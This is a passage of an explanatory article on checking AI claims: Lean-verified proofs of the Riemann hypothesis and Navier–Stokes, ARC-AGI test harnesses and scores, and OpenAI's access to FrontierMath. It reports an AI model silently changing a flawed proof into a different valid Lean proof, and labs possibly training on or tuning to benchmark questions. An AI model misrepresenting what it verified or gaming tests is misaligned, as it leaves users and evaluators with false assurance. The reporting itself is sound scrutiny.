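Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These variants of the zeta function multiply its terms by a repeating pattern of numbers, and mathematicians use them to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathlib had no statement of this hypothesis, so the release includes its own. The communities' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, so fewer people have vouched for the wording of the generalized one.

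A person still has to read the formal statements, but here they are short. Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines for all of them, or 24 with the list of axioms, and removes conditions one at a time to see what each is for.

The main general statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. A suspicious reader might wonder whether the word "strictly" conceals something. It does exclude real zeros. Take the L-function that keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function:

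1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + … = (1 − 2^(−s)) × ζ(s)

The factor in parentheses is zero at s = 2πik/log 2 for every whole number k, and all these zeros have real part 0. The statement would be false if it included them. Mathematicians also exclude them from the generalized hypothesis, so the strict inequality is correct. Rubinstein also explains on his verification page why the statements have their usual meaning.

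Many mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much larger families of L-functions, which the proof doesn't cover. A smaller issue is that Sernau's shorter proof uses a later version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions are the same in both versions but some of the lower-level ones differ, and he has not formally proved that the two sets of statements are equivalent.

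### What the checks leave open

No one can yet explain the whole proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, said the 250,000-page draft surprised him more than the claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

Rubinstein has started writing a readable guide to the proof, with help from Claude and models from two other companies. Its second draft, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 numbered claims in classical language and does not fully prove any of them. Until someone completes such an account, mathematicians can use the theorem but can't easily adapt the proof's methods to other problems.

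A traditional proof posted the same day fared worse. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the proof. But readers using AI models reported problems, and Vakil added a note about them roughly eight hours after posting the draft, according to Torres. Masullo's draft was far harder to verify than Alpöge's code, though it was far easier to read.

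Claude's exact role is also unclear, and a proof file doesn't record who suggested what. Alpöge's note credits Claude with the decisive idea of using theta lifts to imitate repeated vanishing. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. According to Torres, Quanta Magazine described months of repeated, expert-guided work, but the note's timeline covers only six weeks.

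Anthropic had published detailed transcripts for the August result, but the November release consisted of the note and the code. Readers therefore have to take Alpöge's word for the division of labor, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. He announced the proof one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and in his note he called the cynical interpretation of the timing false.

### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

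Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a proof in both prose and Lean. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and another of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved it can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

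OpenAI said its repository contained Lean versions of the results in its papers, and a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the written argument too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that it had not. In their clearest example, the paper and the code contain different versions of the same estimate:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

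Here N⁻¹F is the solution of an equation with input F, and ‖F‖ₘ measures the size of F and its first m derivatives. The paper bounds the solution using four extra derivatives of F. The Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Both arguments sum an infinite series, with terms that shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the code. The faster decay requires the additional derivative.

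The paper and the Lean code also bound the same pressure term differently. The paper's bound depends only on a measure of the fluid's speed, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the speed varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities.

Such mismatches arise naturally when AI translates proofs, because the model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a short proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct roots. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the code would have concluded that the original proof was correct.

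Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI could fairly reply that it promised to formalize its results, not every intermediate step. But mathematicians often borrow lemmas from one another's papers. Someone who relies on the four-derivative estimate is using a claim that Lean never checked, though many people believe Lean checked the paper. The paper therefore needs ordinary peer review.

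The three mathematicians also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general. This part of their argument matters less in practice, because it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular text. When the mathematicians asked GPT-6 Astra about the passages, it took just over three minutes to report each of the two mismatches, though they had to confirm its answers by hand.

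The Riemann proof had no accompanying paper that could contradict its code. When someone writes the argument out in full, readers will want to know whether the prose matches the code.

### Who was first

The Navier–Stokes announcement also started a dispute over credit. Alpöge was involved in that dispute too, through a personal collaboration with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had proved that a smooth force can cause a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and experts saw this as a step toward the Navier–Stokes problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the underlying approach.

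OpenAI says it started work on September 1 after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and later realized that the rumors were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. On September 7 Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. At a press briefing the next day, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied it, saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, according to Bubeck, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

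Both men had used OpenAI's products in their research, which raised the question of whether their drafts had reached the model. OpenAI said nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymized data from their sessions had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. It also recognized their priority on the Euler equations with a force.

The rumor clearly influenced OpenAI, which says it prompted the effort. Knowing that a famous problem may be within reach helps a company decide where to send 10,000 agents. It is harder to tell whether the method also leaked. OpenAI says it assigned every version of the problem, including those with a force, to some group of agents, so its system could have found the method without a tip. The best evidence would be dated prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages. OpenAI says it offered to show the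 prompts to Alpöge and Buckmaster, but that would not help anyone else judge.

Computational Complexity, a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that both sides in the race were using Lean files as time stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow. Buckmaster held back one further result because its Lean check had not finished. A public Lean file is a good time stamp because it records exactly what its authors had proved by a given date, but it doesn't show whether they took the idea from someone else. It also gives researchers a reason to postpone the explanation, since a rival can no longer beat them to the theorem.

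### Hundreds of results, unevenly checked

On October 6 OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. There were 372 at launch, and Quanta Magazine later gave the number as 377. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined what had come with them:

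| Feature of the October release | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI claimed to have fully solved | 63% of 372 |
| Problems solved in special cases | 27% of 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% of 372 |
| Results with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts | 10 |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 |

The release was more open than the unit distance announcement in that OpenAI disclosed it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which let readers calculate a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI also published a procedure for revising the papers alongside the results. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The withdrawal of three proofs in four days suggests that the procedure worked, and Leech and colleagues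 consider such repairs normal in research mathematics.

The checking was far less thorough than for the Riemann hypothesis. About 216 results had no complete Lean proof, so each needed a human referee. For the other 156 or so, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard noted that many of the October results still had not been checked with the tools used to answer his last two questions.

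This is partly because volunteers with large computers will rush to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not one of an obscure conjecture. The checking is also harder to share for the October problems. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, but most of the October problems probably had no formal statement until OpenAI needed one, so someone who knows the field has to read each statement.

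## ARC-AGI, a skeptic's test run by an outside body

Claims about a model's general intelligence are harder to check than a Lean proof, because experts disagree about what intelligence is and each lab can pick the tests that suit its model. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, gives models from many labs the same test, ARC-AGI, and publishes the scores. Chollet, an AI researcher, created the first version in 2019 because he doubted that high scores on other tests were a sign of intelligence.

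### Puzzles that nobody can study for

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, not as its performance at any one task. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize attributes AI's superhuman results at games such as Go to shortcuts based on memorization, which would help little with an unfamiliar game. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve new problems that it wasn't designed or trained for.

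The 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. Each puzzle begins with worked examples, usually about three. A simple one might show several shapes, each beside its mirror image, followed by a new shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the answer exactly, in at most two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world, only ideas that children typically have before age four, such as objects and simple counting.

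Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. One weakness of the test was that a program could solve some puzzles without what Chollet meant by intelligence. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about ten times as long, roughly 300 seconds per puzzle.

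### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize divides each test into sets with different levels of secrecy.

| Set | Who can see it | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | 120, plus a training set | 25 |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and companies whose models it tests | 120 | 55 |
| Private | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners | 120 | 55 |

The official scores of commercial models come from the semi-private set. ARC Prize has to send these questions to the company's servers, so it requires the company to agree not to retain them. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* acknowledges that some questions may leak anyway. To limit the damage, the foundation releases a new version of the test about once a year and watches for suspicious changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores.

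ARC Prize runs each test only once at a given setting, so the result doesn't show how much a model's score varies by chance. It normally gives models no extra tools, and it rules out web search because a search could leak the questions. It publishes models' answers, costs and scores on individual public tasks for the two puzzle tests, and replays of the games for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 replays and reasoning traces to study how the two models reached scores below 0.5%. Outsiders can use the foundation's open-source code to repeat a test on the public tasks, but they have to trust ARC Prize's results on the hidden ones.

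ARC Prize's funding complicates that trust. When it launched its certification program, ARC Prize Verified, in November 2025, it also announced donations from five AI labs. It discloses all donors and says they get no access to hidden questions and no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members who own shares in a lab, advise it or are seeking a job there must stay out of decisions about its models. A panel of academics, including the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, reviews the policy. At the launch, ARC Prize said the panel would audit its testing process, but the current policy describes a "high-level review" that doesn't cover every result.

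These rules are stricter than those a lab's own testers face, but the foundation still needs the labs' cooperation and partly depends on their money. The best evidence of its independence is that it publishes scores unfavorable to its donors.

### A three-point rule on a 120-puzzle test

Independent developers can also ask ARC Prize to verify open-source systems. The foundation accepts a new score only if the system does about equally well on the public and semi-private sets, since a large gap may mean the developer tuned the system to the public questions. The two scores must be within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, within 3 on ARC-AGI-2, and within 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

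The rule for ARC-AGI-2 is tighter than the size of the test can easily support. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 120 puzzles. The standard error, which measures how far its score will typically stray from 50% by luck, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = 0.046, or about 4.6 points

The public score has an error of the same size, so the typical gap between the two scores is larger, about 6.5 points. A system equally good at both sets would get scores within three points of each other only about a third of the time.

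This calculation treats the puzzles as random draws, but ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should bring an untuned system's two scores closer together. The rule is also more reasonable for very strong systems, since at a 95% success rate the error on each score falls to about 2 points. But near 50%, a gap of four or five points is weak evidence of tuning. Small leads on the leaderboard call for similar care, because two points on ARC-AGI-2 amount to two or three puzzles.

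### The o3 that scored 87.5% and the o3 that customers got

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI model called o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI chose how much computing power to use. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) now estimates that those runs cost $2,680 and $456,000, or about $27 and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to attempt each puzzle.

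Chollet accepted that this was a real advance. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. But he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for this, but ARC Prize couldn't tell how much the training had helped, because it had no version of o3 without that training to test.

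OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared with ARC Prize to present the scores at a company event. OpenAI also announced a result there on FrontierMath, a mathematics test it had paid for. Four months later, OpenAI released o3 and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. It scored no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at either setting.

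Some of the drop may come from using less computing power, not from a weaker model. Even so, a customer who bought o3 because of the December scores was not buying the system that earned them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* sensibly urged caution about results from unreleased models. An outside tester can confirm that a lab has a system that earned a given score, but not that the lab will sell it.

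### A small open model and a different explanation for its score

ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked. It could examine the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) much more closely, because Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a lab in Singapore, published the code along with the model in June 2025. HRM had only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 puzzles, yet Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. The Poggio Lab, an MIT research group, gave the score as 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7.

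HRM's creators credited its results to a brain-inspired design, in which a slow "planner" module guides a fast "worker" module. The two modules produce a draft of the answer grid, and HRM then decides whether to submit the draft or feed it back in for more refinement. It also solves many copies of each puzzle with the grid rotated or the colors swapped, then reverses those changes in its answers and takes a majority vote.

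In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private set, in a run that took nine hours and cost $148.50. This was nine points below its public score, a fairly large drop but within the ten-point allowance. ARC Prize thought a model that had merely overfit the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored only 2%.

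The researcher Konstantin Schürholt then led a series of ablations, changing or removing one part of the system at a time.

| Change | Effect on the public score |
|---|---|
| Replacing the planner and worker with a standard transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allowing one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allowing up to eight passes instead of one | Twice as high |
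| Training only on examples from the 400 puzzles in the test | 31% instead of 41% |
| Making 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

A transformer is the kind of network behind most chatbots, and Schürholt hadn't tuned this one for the task. The much-publicized hierarchy therefore contributed little. The refinement loop, which the HRM paper had described only briefly, helped a lot, especially during training. A model trained with many rounds of refinement gained more than 15 points even when it answered in a single pass.

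The experiment with 400 puzzles also shows that HRM learned mainly from the worked examples in the puzzles it was tested on. It never saw the test answers, so this was not cheating. But HRM identifies each puzzle by a code it learned in training, and it can't attempt a puzzle with a new code. Unlike a person, it has to be trained on an unfamiliar puzzle before it can try to solve it.

ARC Prize's analysis had gaps. HRM used more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of its small advantage, and the team ran out of time to train a separate model on each puzzle. But later work supports the main conclusion. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced HRM's two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters, kept the refinement, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and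 colleagues, 2025) then examines how much of that model's performance came from its design and how much from extra computation during the test.

Researchers also disagree about whether HRM reasons. The Poggio Lab wrote that the model "isn't guessing and checking; it's genuinely refining." *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) challenges this. Its modified HRM made more and better guesses, partly by varying the input and using the randomness of training, which raised accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. Outsiders could do this work because they had HRM's code, whereas ARC Prize couldn't have run similar ablations on o3.

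### Games without instructions

By late 2025, ARC Prize had evidence that keeping the test questions secret was no longer enough. It tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the color code ARC-AGI uses. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but couldn't tell whether Google had intended this. A lab could also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train on the successful solutions. The model would then do well on hidden puzzles that resembled the public ones.

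ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaced the puzzles with games, and ARC Prize made the hidden games work differently from the public ones. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by experimenting. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, as well as on how many levels the player completes. For each completed level:

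level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

ARC Prize had ten people try each game, and the human figure for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that uses twice as many actions scores 25% for the level. One that uses ten times as many would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human figure to save money. It caps the credit for beating the human figure, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the total, and it gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that completed only the first three levels, each in the human number of actions, would score 6/15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions on each, it would score 10%.

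A score of 8% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 8% of the games. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is a better guide to how a typical person would score.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month.

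### Should a tester let the model remember its thoughts?

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same short prompt, with no tools and no special harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest of the games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a model's score with a handcrafted harness reflects the skill of the people who built the harness.

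There was an early sign that giving every model the same prompt could still put some at a disadvantage. The test carried each model's visible reply forward to the next turn. OpenAI's and Google's models tended to reply with only a move, so they lost the thinking behind it. In June, ARC Prize changed the prompt to tell models that their replies would carry over. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000.

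On July 29, OpenAI objected that the harness still handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its private reasoning and a summary of older moves, which is how OpenAI had trained it to work and how it works in ChatGPT. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again after every move, and it wrote about six times as much text. OpenAI had used general settings available to any customer, not instructions about the games, so ARC Prize's experiment with handcrafted harnesses didn't answer its objection.

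Chollet largely agreed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general-purpose settings and ruled out harnesses that "contain knowledge about the benchmark format." He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

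The article's headline comparison was weaker than OpenAI's argument because it compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize had designed the public games to be easier, and Sol scored 13.3% on them in ARC Prize's own harness, compared with 7.8% on the semi-private games. But ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder, which contradicts both its paper and these scores.

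ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same interface and lets it carry forward notes of its choice. The other, the "Provider Adapter", uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through both on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort. Results for four of those levels appear below.

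| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning than it did in the standard harness with the most extra reasoning. In the standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the result would support OpenAI's complaint.

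OpenAI has the better case about memory. ARC Prize says it wants to test people and machines in the same way, and the human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a model that forgets its reasoning after each move is not being tested under the same conditions.

But ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the standard harness, which allows direct comparisons between companies and makes a model write its plans in notes that others can read. Those notes showed that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for the objects, controls and planned moves in a game. The adapter preserves reasoning that even ARC Prize can't see. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard harness, and Astra still fell some way short of that.

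### How 99.9% ended up beside 7.8%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. Astra used the adapter, while the other two models used the standard harness. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness and that the changes did not specifically target the test, but it doesn't give the older models' scores under the same conditions.

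An earlier version may have come closer. Within an hour of the announcement, a commenter on kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted OpenAI as estimating that Sol would score around 30% in the same harness. The commenter called the table "extremely misleading" because it nevertheless showed 7.8%. With that estimate, a reader could have made two fair comparisons:

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
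|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30%, by OpenAI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's score is about eight times Sol's in the standard harness and a little over three times Sol's with the adapter. Astra's score with the adapter (99.9%) is nearly thirteen times Sol's score in the standard harness (7.8%). Astra was a large improvement by any of these measures, but part of the gap in the mixed comparison comes from the memory settings rather than the model.

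Many news outlets repeated the mixed comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that its own launch coverage had done so without mentioning the harness. TNW also reported that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness Nvidia had built, which suggests that Astra's near-perfect score was less of an advance over older models than it seemed.

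Other writers reported the figures well. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison gave both scores and what each had cost. The next day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) put the standard score first.

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, but it could have done more to prevent the confusion. Its president, Greg Kamradt, was quoted in OpenAI's announcement describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" without mentioning the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column.

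### The cost limit and Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000. All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded that cap. The cheapest cost $17,332, and together they cost about $358,000. The run that scored 99.9% cost $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize has not explained the exception in its policy or in its report on Astra. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. The published costs are based on retail prices, but ARC Prize accepts free computing credits from labs and may have spent much less. It hasn't said whether it received credits for these runs. In June it noticed that Opus 4.8 had gone slightly over the limit and promised a strict cap for each game, but Astra's costs suggest that it later relaxed or dropped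 the cap.

In 2024 ARC Prize ranked o3's score of 75.7% but not its 87.5%, because the run that produced the higher score had cost too much. By that standard, it would have ranked none of Astra's scores. An exception may be sensible, since a test of the best models is of little use if it excludes them on price, but ARC Prize asks labs to follow its rules and should explain any change it makes to them.

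ARC Prize was stricter about data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its terms required the company to keep what users sent to the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because doing so under those terms would have exposed the hidden questions. Fable 5 now has official scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but neither it nor its successor, Fable 5.1, has one on ARC-AGI-3. The refusal left a gap in the public record on one of the year's most important models, but accepting the terms would have given Anthropic a stored copy of the questions and made all its later scores harder to trust.

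### What a near-perfect score doesn't prove

ARC Prize found that Astra, with OpenAI's adapter and at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games that AI could finish. It acknowledged in its report that Astra had proved this prediction wrong.

ARC Prize still wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player can learn everything relevant by pressing a few keys, while much of ordinary life is more open-ended. ARC Prize had also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's success, that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

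Opus 5 also raised some doubt about how far skill at these games carries over to other tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game with an unusual combination of rules. Kamradt replied that a single bad game proves little, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and nobody outside the company can settle the matter without knowing what was in the training data.

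Chollet deliberately replaces his test whenever a model beats it, and a critic could fairly complain about this. In 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. Each new test is an attempt to find such tasks, and a failed attempt would count as evidence for AGI. But this standard has no deadline, since one more such task is always enough to postpone the conclusion.

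By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. Eight months earlier, the best score was 0.5%. ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves or invent things without a set goal. Those abilities will be harder to score than a game because nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

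## FrontierMath, a secret test paid for by a lab it measures

ARC Prize takes donations from AI labs but gives donors no access to its hidden questions. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath began with looser rules on funder access. OpenAI paid for it and can read most of the problems and solutions, while rival labs can't. OpenAI also uses FrontierMath scores to compare its models with its rivals'.

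### How the test works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath from original problems that mathematicians wrote for it. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has published only 12 of the current 338 problems.

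Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) prints the exact instructions that models receive. A model can think at length and run Python code, with each run limited to 30 seconds. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The model must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the session ends at a million. Epoch also publishes its testing code and complete logs for the public problems, so outsiders can see what the testing setup allows.

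Because a computer checks the answers, Epoch can test a new model without recruiting mathematicians to read its work. But the computer checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number through a faulty argument gets full credit. This should be rare when the answer is long.

### What the problem authors didn't know

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 with a paper that didn't mention OpenAI. Epoch had paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored only 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support at about the same time but didn't reveal that OpenAI could see the problems.

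In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained on the contributors' behalf that Epoch had asked them to guard against leaks but had not told them who was paying. The post's author believed that even some of the paper's named authors had been unaware of the funding. According to the post, most contributors had the impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Without knowing about the funding, a mathematician who didn't want to work for OpenAI had no chance to refuse.

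Epoch confirmed most of this within days. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions except for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score.

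That contract explains why the November paper left OpenAI out, but Epoch AI conceded that it could still have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they agreed to take part.

### OpenAI's assurance and the held-out problems

The contributors' complaint was about consent, while skeptics of the 25% score worried that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the problems. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that prohibited this, and OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way.

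The breadth of that statement matters because a lab can inflate a score without training on the questions. Suppose its engineers have ten versions of a model and release the one that does best on the test. The winner's score will be partly luck, even if none of the ten has seen an answer. The LessWrong post repeated a second-hand report that OpenAI used FrontierMath for this kind of validation. OpenAI's denial, read literally, covers that too. The dates also support OpenAI, since the mathematicians had begun writing problems only around September 2024 and o3 was ready by December. But outsiders had no document to inspect, so they had to rely on what OpenAI said about its own conduct and what another company said about an unwritten promise.

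The 50 reserved problems were Epoch's remedy. OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions, so Epoch could test a model on problems whose solutions no lab had. Epoch first wrote as if this held-out set already existed, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, later corrected this and said it was still in development. Glazer thought OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on those problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

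The held-out set made cheating harder but not impossible. A lab that has the problem statements can hire mathematicians to solve them, or let a model practice on them and keep the answers on which many attempts agree. Both take much more work than reading a solution file.

### o3 scores 10%

Epoch published its own result for o3 in April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model. The score was about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced.

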